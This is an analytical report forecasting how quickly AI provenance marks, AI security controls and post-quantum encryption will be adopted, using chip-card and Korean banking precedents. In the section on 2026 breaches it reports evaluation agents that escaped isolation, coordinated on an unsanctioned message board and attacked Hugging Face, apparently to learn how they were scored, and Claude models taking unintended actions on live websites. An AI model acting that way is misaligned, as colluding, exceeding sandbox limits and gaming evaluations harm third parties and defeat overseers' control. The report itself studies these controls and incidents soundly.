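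Marks of origin are most likely to fail at the platforms that are supposed to display them. The best evidence comes from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Over three weeks in 2025, it made 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which had all promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of the posts, or 33 percent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool.

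Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. These rates cover the easy cases, since the reporter openly used well-known tools that mostly mark their output. The files weren't a random sample of what people post, and results varied with the device used to upload them.

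A missing label doesn't show which company failed. The generator may not have added a mark, or the platform may not have read it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped build C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally.

People who want to check a picture themselves have trouble too. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies with many users. They found none at seven of them, according to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised every image made by its own company's tool.

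Marks are still rare on the wider web. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) found signed records on 15 of the 6,845 images that its crawler had collected by July, or 0.22 percent.

### Nobody can charge back a missing mark

By the rule of thumb for upgrades, a company has no reason to pay to prevent a loss it doesn't bear. The generator and the platform are in that position, because the $20,000 loss falls entirely on the restaurant, which has nothing to upgrade. Viewers could check the picture, but most lose nothing by believing it.

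Card networks fixed a similar mismatch by moving losses between parties who had already signed contracts. They could do this because the issuer has a record of each payment's amount, the shop and whether the terminal read the chip or the stripe. A picture, however, may pass through a phone, a messaging app and two platforms before the restaurant's owner sees it, and the file doesn't show whether any of them dropped its record of origin.

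A surviving watermark would help a little, because it could show that the picture came from a generator that normally attaches records, but it wouldn't show who dropped this picture's record. To trace that, platforms would have to log whether each upload arrived with a record. A regulator could then write a rule much like the liability shift, requiring a platform that received a record and discarded it to pay for harm that a label would probably have prevented. Courts would still have to decide how many diners the label would have reassured, which is much harder than reading the amount of a card payment.

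California comes closest to a contract sanction by requiring a company that licenses its generator to others to revoke a licence within 96 hours if the licensee has disabled the marks. ComplianceHub (2026) expects this duty to change commercial contracts. The sanction applies to licensees but not to the platforms that carry the pictures.

Marks on AI content also have an incentive problem that chip cards never had. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that LinkedIn recommends low-effort AI posts less often and that Snapchat stopped recommending wholly AI-made videos in one of its main feeds in August. Creators may therefore lose viewers if they leave the mark on a video, which gives them a reason to remove it. Browsers put their "not secure" warning on sites that had not upgraded, but these platforms may end up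 penalising the files that carry the mark.

News agencies have the opposite incentive for genuine pictures, because they want people to know which photographs are theirs. The BBC and the Canadian broadcaster CBC attach records of origin to some of their material, and Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a British government trial in October 2026. A news agency can also require its photographers to use cameras that sign their images and its editors to check the signatures, without waiting for anyone else.

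### What the laws require

Three sets of rules now apply, and they differ most in what they require of platforms.

| Law | AI generators | Platforms | Cameras and phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | New systems since 2 August 2026, older ones since 2 December 2026 | Encouraged to keep marks, under draft guidelines | No duty for ordinary photographs |
| California AI Transparency Act | Since 2 August 2026, with over one million monthly users | From 1 January 2027, with over two million monthly users | Devices first produced for sale from 1 January 2028 |
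| China's labelling measures | Since 1 September 2025 | Since 1 September 2025 | No duty for ordinary photographs |

EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but gave generators already on the market only four extra months to start marking their output. The law firm briefing *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (Goodwin, 2026) stressed that the other transparency duties had started on time. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to William Fry's *Part 1* (2026). *Part 1* also reported that the European Commission's draft guidelines do not require companies that merely pass on other people's content to preserve the marks.

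California fills that gap. From January, its large platforms must detect records that follow a widely adopted standard, show users what they contain and let them inspect the data. The state delayed the first duties by seven months, but they are now in force. A violation costs $5,000. Each day counts as a new one, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, so one continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million a year. If keeping and showing the records cost a platform $5 million a year (an invented figure), paying the fines would be cheaper for two such violations but not for three. Only public authorities can sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), so the restaurant could recover nothing under the Act. Washington State's similar law takes effect in February 2027.

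China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content go furthest, requiring generators to add both visible labels and hidden metadata. Platforms must check for the metadata and tell viewers whether the content is definitely, possibly or apparently AI-made.

### Mechanism, outcome and the Korean warning

Article 50 of the EU law is worded as an outcome rule, requiring marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies may sign to show that they comply, prescribes a mechanism. Images, audio and video need both a signed record and a watermark. Text that can't carry metadata needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The short note in the earlier example shows why very short text is exempt.

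According to IPTC (2026), only C2PA meets the code's description of signed metadata. Signatories may still use another technique if they can prove that it works at least as well. The Commission must review the code at least every two years. California's rules refer to widely adopted standards without naming one. China's rules come closest to purely prescribing a mechanism, because a compulsory national standard fixes the form of the labels.

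None of the three sets the outcome that Kim and colleagues had in mind for Korean banks, that customers shouldn't lose money. Even the EU's outcome is a property of the mark, so a generator can comply in full and the restaurant can still lose its bookings.

The Korean warning only partly applies. Korean customers had to install programs that spies later used to enter their computers, whereas viewers of marked pictures don't have to install anything. The EU code also gives companies a way to replace an outdated technique, which Korean banks lacked until 2015.

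Some of the burden could still fall on people the rules don't protect. Masnick (2026) retells an example from WITNESS about a documentary maker who films corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass the footage to reporters anonymously. Her editing software, which supports C2PA, asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If those details end up in the signed record, they could identify her even if she never used AI. WITNESS supports transparency rules in general, but in April it asked for stronger privacy protection in the EU code. Masnick also objects that a mark meaning "AI was used" doesn't distinguish a non-native speaker who had her grammar corrected from someone who invented a news story.

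### A few firms, or any laptop

The best reason to expect faster adoption than in banking is that few companies need to act. Google makes a leading image generator, Android, Chrome and YouTube, so it controls every step from making a picture to displaying it. OpenAI already uses Google's watermark, and TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July. By late 2026 the marking section of the EU code had 95 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral, according to the European Commission (2026). They have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, so that a journalist needn't try each company's tool. The changes require only software, and Brendan Quinn, who runs IPTC, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to adopt C2PA immediately and lack only the will.

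The first reason to expect slow adoption is that anyone can download some models, run them on a laptop, and delete the code that adds the marks. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) lists this among the ways such schemes fail. The EU's rules cover open-source systems, and from January California will forbid websites to offer generators that don't comply. Neither rule removes the copies that people already have. Whoever faked the rats has a good reason to use such a copy, so pictures made to deceive will be the least likely to carry marks.

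Platforms also can't refuse unmarked content. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that removing a record will be pointless only when its absence makes people suspicious, which requires marks on genuine pictures too. If IPTC's sample is representative, a platform that penalized every image without a record today would penalize 99.8 percent of them. The marked share would pass half in mid-2031 if it tripled every year, or in mid-2034 if it doubled. Banks could decline swiped cards once nearly every customer had a chip, but platforms will still receive old family photographs, which will never get a signature from the camera that took them.

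### A conditional forecast

By the end of 2027, at least nine in ten images from the largest companies' own generators will probably carry both a signed record and a watermark when they leave the generator. The companies have the technology, the law requires the marks, and adding them costs little.

How much platforms label depends on California. If the state enforces its January duty, there is perhaps a two-in-three chance that a test like Indicator's in late 2027 would find most large platforms labelling at least 80 percent of files that arrive with a record. If a court blocks the duty or nobody enforces it, the figure will probably stay nearer to half. If 70 percent of the AI images people post arrive with a record and platforms label 80 percent of those, viewers would see labels on only 56 percent of all posted AI images (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56). The share would be much lower for pictures made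 to deceive.

The signing of genuine photographs will spread first among organisations that control both the signing and the checking, such as news agencies and governments, and perhaps insurers that ask for photographs of damage. Many of these could require signatures by 2029. Ordinary users will follow as they replace their phones. If Californians keep a phone for four years on average and all new models comply from 2028, about half the phones in use there will be able to sign pictures by 2030 and nearly all by 2032. Apple could bring those dates forward by signing photographs by default before the law requires it.

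A large platform is unlikely to treat all unmarked pictures as suspect before 2032, and even then it would probably have to exempt older ones.

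## What does the record predict for security controls on AI systems?

Marks on AI-generated images depend on several companies, but a firm can usually restrict its own AI system without help from others. Under the rule of thumb for upgrades, it only has to compare the cost of the restriction with its share of the loss.

### Six controls

Suppose an accounting firm with 200 staff rents an AI assistant that reads clients' tax files and drafts letters. The main controls would look like this:

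- Narrow permissions let the assistant open only the files of the client it is working for, and an employee approves each letter before it goes out.
- Isolation keeps it on a machine that can't reach the payroll system or the open internet.
- Logging records every file it opens, in a place where it can't edit the record.
- Protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is the AI company's job. Anyone who copies them has the model.
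- Incident reporting means that the firm tells the client, and any authority the law names, when a tax return goes to a stranger.
- An outside audit brings in someone the firm doesn't employ to check that the other controls work.

Reporting and audits don't stop an attack. They let clients, insurers and courts find out whether the firm had the other controls.

### How many firms have them?

The best count from 2026 covers ordinary security at Korean financial firms. Regulators had inspected 555 firms across 12 areas by 8 October and found deficiencies at 130 of them, or 23.4 percent, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). The deficiencies included missed security updates, neglected systems that manufacturers no longer supported, a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, and gaps in how firms authenticated and authorised external systems.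 They were relatively common among electronic payment providers and online investment firms.

The inspectors didn't count restrictions on the firms' own AI systems, so the other 76.6 percent may not have those. But AI controls depend on ordinary ones. A firm that can't limit what an outside system can do probably can't limit what an AI agent can do either, and a log helps little if nobody watches it at night. So the share of firms with all six controls is probably well below three-quarters, even in a heavily regulated industry.

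Staffing at the big banks supports the same conclusion. *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (Lee, 2026) uses data that four of these banks gave to a member of parliament. KB Kookmin had 17 dedicated security specialists among 1,673 IT employees, or 1 percent, compared with about 6 percent at Shinhan and Woori. The security chiefs at all four banks also held other posts, and KB Kookmin's held five in all. Only Woori could name an occasion in the past three years when its security chief had blocked or delayed a decision.

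### Was 2026 the year of the great breach?

The theft of Target's card data in 2013 did little to speed up the adoption of chip cards in the United States. Three sets of events in 2026 are more likely to have changed behaviour.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored them.

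The company that built the agents had failed to isolate them, and another company suffered the break-in. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Anthropic also reviewed its own work and reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Both companies took these steps within three months and without a legal deadline.

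On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, OpenAI will bear a cost for harm that began on someone else's computers.

In late October thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported. Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was that the tool belonged to Binance. The theft is too recent to show much effect on other firms. But an exchange's managers don't need a lawsuit to see the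 danger of an AI tool with broad permissions when it gives access to the firm's own vaults.

The third set of events, a wave of break-ins at Korean financial firms, did less damage but produced far better data. The attackers used AI against ordinary systems, so the break-ins are direct evidence of how fast firms improve security under pressure, but only indirect evidence of how fast they restrict their own AI.

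### Korea's autumn, measured in won

Shinhan Bank reported on 1 October that a breach had exposed about 25,000 customers' names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin and Hana reported much smaller leaks the next day. By early November regulators had counted 40 incidents at 37 firms, more than 470,000 leaked records and about 1 billion won ($745,000) in stolen money, according to The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026). The thieves took the money from the firms' own accounts, not from customers' accounts.

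Some of the official details changed or conflict. KB Kookmin first counted 119 affected customers and later 2,210. In October the regulator said the leaked data included names and national identification numbers, but in November it said the data included neither.

Customers seemed to react quickly. Park (2026) reported in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* that demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, fell at the five largest banks from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, a drop of 20.1 trillion won ($15 billion), or 3 percent.

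The breaches may not have caused most of October's outflow. The same banks lost 56.4 trillion won of demand deposits in July, after the central bank raised interest rates (임, 2026, *금리상승기 예금으로 몰리는 뭉칫돈…5대은행, 한달새 42조↑*). That is 1.8 trillion won a day, the same pace as in October, without any wave of breaches.

Over the summer, money leaving low-interest deposits had largely moved into fixed-term deposits at the same banks. Between the end of June and 18 September, fixed-term deposits rose by 59.9 trillion won while low-interest deposits fell by 51.5 trillion (임, 2026, *5대 은행, 입출식예금 51조 줄때 정기예금 60조↑…예대마진 방어 부담*). In early October, by contrast, fixed-term deposits also fell, by 2.7 trillion won, so money was leaving the banks altogether. Frightened customers could explain this, but so could investors buying stocks after share prices fell that month.

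Whatever the cause, it didn't last. Banks raised their short-term rates, with special offers of up to 4 percent (이데일리, *해킹 사태에 자금 썰물…단기 금리 올려 '집토끼' 잡는 은행들*, 2026). By late October, deposits had risen by 11 trillion won that month, which *집값 상승·‘빚투’에 10월 가계대출 2.6조 늘어… 은행 예금 11조 ↑* (송, 2026) attributed to money returning from the stock market. Demand deposits were growing again in November (이, *5대 은행 가계대출 두달째 증가…주담대도 8개월째 늘어*, 2026).

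The banks' plans for 2027 changed more than their deposits did.

| Bank | Customers affected | Security budget, 2026 (billion won) | Planned for 2027 (billion won) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | about 25,000 | 40.6 | 115 | 2.8 |
| Hana | 89 | 31.8 | 100.1 | 3.1 |
| Woori | none reported | 61.6 | 76.3 | 1.2 |
| KB Kookmin | 2,210 | 86.1 | over 100, not final | about 1.2 |

Hana's ratio assumes that the 31.8 billion won covers the whole year, which Lee leaves unclear. The increases are largest at the banks that had budgeted least before, so those banks are catching up with the others. The size of the increases doesn't follow the number of customers affected.

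Direct losses can't explain Shinhan's increase of 74.4 billion won, because thieves took only about 1 billion won from the whole industry. Lost deposits explain a little more of it. If Shinhan had lost a fifth of the 20 trillion won and replaced it with three-month deposits at 3 percent, the interest would have cost about 10 billion won a month (4 trillion × 0.03 ÷ 12). The loss would have had to last about seven months to match the new spending, but the banks' demand deposits were recovering within two.

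The executives' own jobs probably mattered more. *Bank hacking spree raises stakes for upcoming CEO reshuffle* (Lee, 2026) reports that the chief executives of all five banks had terms ending in December and that the breaches could affect whether they were reappointed. *CEOs of major banks grilled at Assembly audit over AI cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) describes their appearance before a parliamentary audit on 19 October, where they apologised or promised better security. The regulator then threatened to hold chief executives accountable for serious failures. The rule of thumb counts a firm's losses but not a manager's fear of losing a job, which can be strong even when the firm has lost little.

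Companies also don't always spend the budgets they announce. KB Kookmin expects to use only 52 billion of this year's 86.1 billion won, leaving about 34 billion unspent. That is more than twice the roughly 14 billion it may add next year.

### A rule that kept AI out

In March 2013 a cyberattack disabled computers at several Korean banks and broadcasters. Regulators responded that year with the network separation rule, which requires financial firms to keep internal networks apart from the internet. With the networks separated, an intruder who takes over an employee's web browser has no direct route to the systems that hold accounts.

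The rule limited hackers' access for years, but it also limited what the banks could use. The most capable AI models run on their makers' servers, and many security services run in the cloud. A bank could not simply connect a leading model to its internal systems to search them for weaknesses. By 2026 attackers were using AI agents freely, while the banks needed special permission to use similar tools in defence.

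The regulator began to make exceptions before the autumn attacks. In May, the Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) announced one-year exemptions for security work. Only 49 firms could apply, each with at least 10 trillion won in assets and 1,000 staff, and about ten would get an exemption in the first round. Exempted firms had to add other safeguards and report what they learned. In September the commission lowered the thresholds to 2 trillion won and 300 staff, which 59 firms met, and let 16 electronic financial service providers apply under separate criteria. It planned to choose 15 of these 75 firms. If both rounds filled with different firms, 25 would have exemptions, or about 4 percent of the 580 firms that the regulator set out to check in November.

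The regulator now plans to phase the rule out. A task force will draft a replacement based on AI defences by the end of March 2027, and the best-prepared firms will move first. Park (2026) reported in *Fighting AI with AI* that Hwang Suk-jin, a security professor at Dongguk University, objected to the plan. Hwang argued that the rule had stopped intrusions from spreading to critical systems, and that regulators should vary the degree of separation with the importance of the data instead of working to a deadline.

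Hwang's caution fits the October inspections better than the banks' complaint does. The inspectors mostly found missing updates, unsupported equipment and unmonitored systems, and the separation rule didn't prevent firms from fixing those. A firm that can't keep up with updates will not become safer by connecting its core systems to the internet. The banks' case is stronger for the future, because they may soon have too little time to install updates by hand. According to one bank's privacy chief in *Fines for data breaches set to triple* (Yu, 2026), the time between finding a weakness and attacking it had shrunk from three months to ten minutes.

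The separation rule resembles the old requirement to install security plugins. In both cases, regulators prescribed a mechanism that suited the threats at the time and kept it after the threats changed. The separation rule has held up better because it still blocks some attacks and doesn't put vulnerable software on anyone's computer.

### When would a firm pay for controls?

Suppose there is a 4 percent chance each year that someone hijacks the accounting firm's assistant and leaks the tax files. A leak would cost the firm $1 million and its clients $3 million. Narrower permissions, isolation and logging would cost $70,000 a year and halve the chance of a leak. They would reduce the combined expected loss by $80,000 a year (half of 0.04 × $4 million), which is more than they cost, so the firm ought to buy them. Whether it does depends on who pays for a leak. The third and fourth rows assume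 that the clients can recover their losses from the firm.

| Who bears the losses from a leak | Firm's yearly saving from the controls | Does it buy them? |
|---|---|---|
| Firm and clients each bear their own | $20,000 | No |
| Firm bears both, because a court makes it pay the clients | $80,000 | Yes |
| Insurer pays both, at the same premium for every firm | $0 | No |
| Firm bears both, because its insurer excludes AI | $80,000 | Yes |
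| Firm and clients each bear their own, but the firm must publish a policy and report leaks | $20,000 | No |

An insurer can therefore speed up the adoption of controls or remove the reason for them. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. An exclusion puts the loss back on the firm, but a blanket exclusion treats careful and careless firms alike. Cover that depended on controls would work more like the chip-card rule, which let a shop avoid the loss by buying a terminal. To offer that, insurers need data on which controls prevent losses, and they have few years of claims to learn from.

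### Liability shifts and paperwork

Pressure on AI developers and users resembles the chip-card liability shift to the extent that a company pays when its controls fail and saves money by improving them.

| Source of pressure | What a company pays if its controls fail | What it gains from good controls |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits such as California's | Damages or penalties, perhaps years later | A better defence in court |
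| Korea's privacy fines | Up to 3 percent of relevant revenue, or 10 percent in the worst cases | Up to 40 percent off the fine |
| Insurers' AI exclusions | Claims that a policy would have covered | Fewer claims, but no better terms |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing for the failure itself | Nothing directly |
| Illinois's audits | Nothing for the failure itself | A better audit report |
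| White House accord | Nothing fixed | Political goodwill |

Korea's fine comes closest. An amended privacy law took effect on 11 September and raised the maximum fine from 3 to 10 percent of relevant revenue. It also made chief executives explicitly responsible for overseeing data protection, and companies that have steadily invested in data protection can have their fines reduced by up to 40 percent. For a hypothetical bank with 10 trillion won in relevant revenue, the largest possible fine is 1 trillion won and the reduction is worth up to 400 billion won, which is more than five years of Shinhan's planned increase.

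Few of the firms hit in the autumn are likely to face that maximum. The 10 percent ceiling applies only to wilful misconduct or gross negligence that either caused repeated breaches within three years or harmed at least 10 million people. The 40 incidents together exposed fewer than half a million records, so most firms would fall under the old 3 percent ceiling, if the regulator fines them at all. Fines below the ceiling can still be large. In July the phone company KT had to pay 53.9 billion won ($37.4 million) for a breach affecting more than 16,000 users, according to The Korea Times' *KT fined $37.4 mil. over data leak via illegal base stations* (2026). That is a little over 3 million won per user.

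The fines go to the state, not to the people whose data leaked, as Kim (2026) complains in the headline of *A ‘10% hacking fine’ that benefits only the government*. That doesn't weaken the deterrent, since a company loses the same amount either way. But victims have less reason to report a leak if nobody will pay them, so regulators find out about fewer leaks. The new ceiling on fines hasn't ended large breaches, though eleven weeks is too short to judge its effect. By late November the state power company and the online post office had both suffered large breaches, according to *한전 이어 우체국까지…개인정보 유출 '매출 10% 과징금' 시대 법적 쟁점은* (유, 2026).

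The American state laws mostly require documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered and a fiftieth of Korea's highest rate. Illinois goes further and will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

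The White House accord comes sooner but is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors will start work before they have a common standard to check against.

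Paperwork can still strengthen other pressures, such as insurance and lawsuits. Incident reports could help insurers price risk and could supply the kind of loss figures that Korea never published for its plugins. A published framework gives a court a record of what the company promised, which would make a suit like California's easier to argue.

### Would fines be enough?

The banking record supports the view that liability speeds up the adoption of controls. British banks cut scam losses once they had to refund victims, and the worst performers improved most. Korean banks also began preparing before higher fines took effect. Shinhan set up a joint security task force and by June was hiring staff to run simulated attacks. KB Kookmin opened a cybersecurity centre and roughly doubled its budget in 2026 from 43.3 billion won the year before, although it expects to spend only about a fifth more.

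Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity who chairs Soongsil University's AI committee, disagrees. In the interview *Fines won't fix problem* (Lee, 2026), Lim argued that hacked companies are victims too, that their budgets and skills vary widely, and that people can't keep up with AI agents. Lim said tougher penalties might push companies to improve, but wouldn't let them fend off such attacks alone. Lim wants the president's office to lead a task force to build a shared national platform, on which AI would check users' behaviour continuously and adjust their access in real time.

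Lim's argument is most convincing for small firms. A payment company with thirty employees can't hire a night shift of security specialists, however large the fine. The argument is much weaker for a large bank that left about 40 percent of its security budget unspent, and for firms that ignored repeated warnings about updates.

A national platform could expose many firms to the same flaw. Korean banks have shared security software across the country, and one flaw in it gave North Korean hackers a way into many organisations at once. If Lim's platform controlled access at hundreds of firms, a mistake in it could let attackers into all of them or lock everyone out. The state could help small firms with less risk by paying for inspections and testing tools. The Financial Services Commission promised this support to smaller technology firms in May.

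Liability can also slow controls down. An urgent update may crash a bank's payment system, and if the regulator punishes crashes, the manager's safe choice is to wait. The Commission has therefore promised reduced penalties, or none, for minor faults caused by security updates if the bank restores service promptly and protects customers. A heavy fine for each breach also gives a firm a reason not to look hard for breaches. Rules that punish late reporting more than the breach itself would reduce that problem.

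### What to expect by 2028

Controls will probably spread fastest where a firm's AI system can lose the firm's own money. By the end of 2027, most large banks and cryptocurrency exchanges will probably require a person or a separate system to approve large payments that an AI tool starts, and log what the tool does. Binance's experience has shown them how much an insecure tool can cost. Leading AI companies also have good reason to protect their model weights from competitors, but they bear less of the loss if a criminal uses a stolen model to harm other people.

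Controls that protect people outside the company depend more on the courts. If California wins its suit, or settles for a large sum and binding conditions, there is perhaps a three-in-four chance that within 18 months the largest developers will let outsiders test how well their agents are isolated before risky evaluations. If a judge dismisses the suit and no similar one succeeds, the chance that they will do so by the end of 2028 is closer to one in three, and Illinois's first audits will be the main source of pressure on them.

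At least five of the six companies in the White House accord will probably have hired auditors by the end of March 2027, since hiring an auditor costs little. There is perhaps a one-in-three chance that at least one of them will have published an audit detailed enough to show which controls failed by the end of 2027.

If Korean regulators impose at least one large fine or remove a chief executive over the autumn breaches, there is about a two-in-three chance that a similar inspection in late 2027 will find deficiencies at fewer than 15 percent of firms, down from 23.4 percent. If they do neither, executives will have less to fear once the reappointments are over, and the figure is more likely to stay near 20 percent. The largest banks could be released from the network separation rule during 2027 or 2028. Small firms will probably still be subject to it in 2029, because few have qualified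 for exemptions so far.

Small firms elsewhere may get their controls from the companies that rent AI to them. If the provider of the accounting firm's assistant switched on narrow permissions and logging for every customer, each would pay far less than $70,000, and most would never have to decide whether to add the controls. Providers could do this in 2027. They may hold back because a restricted assistant is less useful and customers can move to a rival with looser settings, much as online shoppers abandoned purchases when a password page appeared. A rule that applied to all providers on the same date would remove the fear of losing customers to looser rivals. It would not cover firms that run downloaded models on their own machines, and many of those firms will probably still lack basic controls in 2030.

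## How many years should a forecast allow, and where does the comparison fail?

The forecasts for agents, marks of origin and security controls started from the details of each technology. Reference-class forecasting starts instead from similar past cases. Forecasters measure how long each one took and adjust the result for differences they can explain.

Suppose a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, but the neighbours' last five kitchens took 8, 9, 11, 14 and 26 weeks. The household should start from the middle figure, 11 weeks, because the neighbours' times include any surprises they had, which a builder can't list in advance and so leaves out of the promise. If pipes caused most of the neighbours' delays and this household is keeping its old pipes, it might lower that to nine.

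### Years from standard to use

The table shows how long it took, after a standard was agreed, for somebody with power over the users to announce a date, and how long after that announcement the new method took to reach half and then nine tenths of use. Asterisks mark estimates.

| Case | Standard to announced date | Announcement to half of use | Announcement to nine tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip cards | about 14* | about 7* | about 11 |
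| British chip cards | about 5* | 2 to 3* | about 4* |
| Korean banking certificates | 3 | under 1* | under 1* |
| Europe's strong authentication | 0 | 3 to 6* | Not reached by 2024 |
| Web encryption | about 21* | under 1* | 3 to 4* |
| Email policies (DMARC) | about 8½ | just over 2 | Not reached by 2026 |
| Signed internet addresses (DNSSEC) | No date after 17 years | 6 percent in 2022 | Not reached |
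| Dropping Korean security programs | No date 11 years after the duty ended | Not reached | Not reached |

Most of the estimates fill gaps between measurements. Chips handled 18.61 percent of American in-person payments at the end of 2016 and nearly 90 percent in 2022, so they probably passed half in 2018 or 2019. Nobody seems to have counted the use of Korean certificates in 2002, but the law left most online banking customers no alternative. Engineers published the specifications for web encryption in about 1995, DNSSEC in about 2005 and DMARC in about 2015.

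The halfway point also depends on what is counted. The email row counts any published DMARC policy among the top 1.8 million domains. Only about 23 percent of those domains have a policy that acts on forged mail, so if only those policies counted, email would not yet have reached the halfway point.

The wait for a deadline ranged from zero to 21 years, with a median of about seven, and two cases never got one. Once a deadline was set, usage reached 50 percent within about seven years in every case, with a median of a little over two. This overstates the speed somewhat, because encryption already covered 42 percent of Chrome's Android traffic when Google announced its warnings. Even so, a forecaster should spend more effort on who might set a deadline than on how fast engineers can install the technology.

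### How good were the forecasts of 2015?

People also made forecasts at the time, including several around the American chip-card deadline. The Congressional Research Service recorded the estimate of the EMV Migration Forum, an industry body that coordinated the switch. Greene's *New. Different. Better?*, written for a retail trade magazine, collected four more, and Business Insider's *The US EMV Migration Report* gave the forecast of the company's research arm.

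| Source of the forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EMV Migration Forum | 25% of retailers ready on 1 October 2015 | Probably about a tenth* |
| Survey by the National Retail Federation | 23% of retailers fully ready by then, another 66% partly | Probably about a tenth took chips* |
| Mercator | 26% of terminals ready by the end of 2015 | 36% of storefronts took chips in September 2016 |
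| Javelin | 271 million chip cards by the end of 2015 | Visa alone had 159 million in September 2015 |
| Business Insider | Migration complete at the end of 2017 | 59% of storefronts took chips in December 2017 |
| Forrester | No broad adoption until 2020 | 80% of storefronts in June 2019, nearly 90% of payments in 2022 |

The Forum had already cut its forecast to 25 percent, after earlier estimates as high as 44 percent, but 25 percent was probably still too high. Visa counted about 392,000 locations that accepted its chip cards in September 2015. Those locations would be 25 percent of the total only if fewer than 1.6 million American shops and restaurants took cards, but several million did.

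Retailers' own plans were the least accurate forecast. Nearly nine in ten of the retailers surveyed expected at least a partial rollout by the deadline, but a year after it only 36 percent of storefronts accepted chip cards. This comparison is rough, because the survey may have reached mostly large chains, and a chain could call itself partly ready with one working shop. Mercator's figure for terminals may have been close, because big stores have many terminals and upgraded early. Javelin's forecast also looks reasonable, since it implied chips on a little under a quarter of the country's cards, and about 22 percent of Visa's cards had them three months earlier.

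Business Insider expected the migration to be complete a little over two years after the deadline, and Forrester expected "broad adoption" in four to five. Chips took nearly seven years to reach 90% of payments, about 1.4 to 3 times as long as the two firms expected. Forrester's forecast was the most useful of the six for planning, though "broad adoption" is vague enough to fit several dates. The ratio comes from one migration in one country, but using it to adjust an optimistic forecast is better than making no adjustment.

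### A live test: the move to post-quantum encryption

Post-quantum cryptography is a set of encryption and signature methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers, which may one day break the methods that now protect web traffic, online banking and card payments. Switching to it means replacing the older methods in every browser, server and payment system that uses them.

AI companies and banks have to make this switch during the same years, so it is a useful test of whether AI companies move faster. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that both companies would finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, rather than "several years out" as previously planned. While testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no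 immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had advised those who run national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch (NSA, 2026). It also warned that some devices check their own software with methods built into the hardware, which may be impossible to update. The same day, eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, urged every organisation to hurry, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

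Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that an executive order earlier that year had already brought the deadline for federal agencies forward from 2035 to 2030. Google is aiming for 2029, and new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant encryption from 1 January 2027.

Banks have published slower timetables:

- The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), written for the finance ministers and central bank governors of seven large economies, suggests 2030 to 2032 for critical systems and 2035 for the rest. It sets no regulatory expectations.
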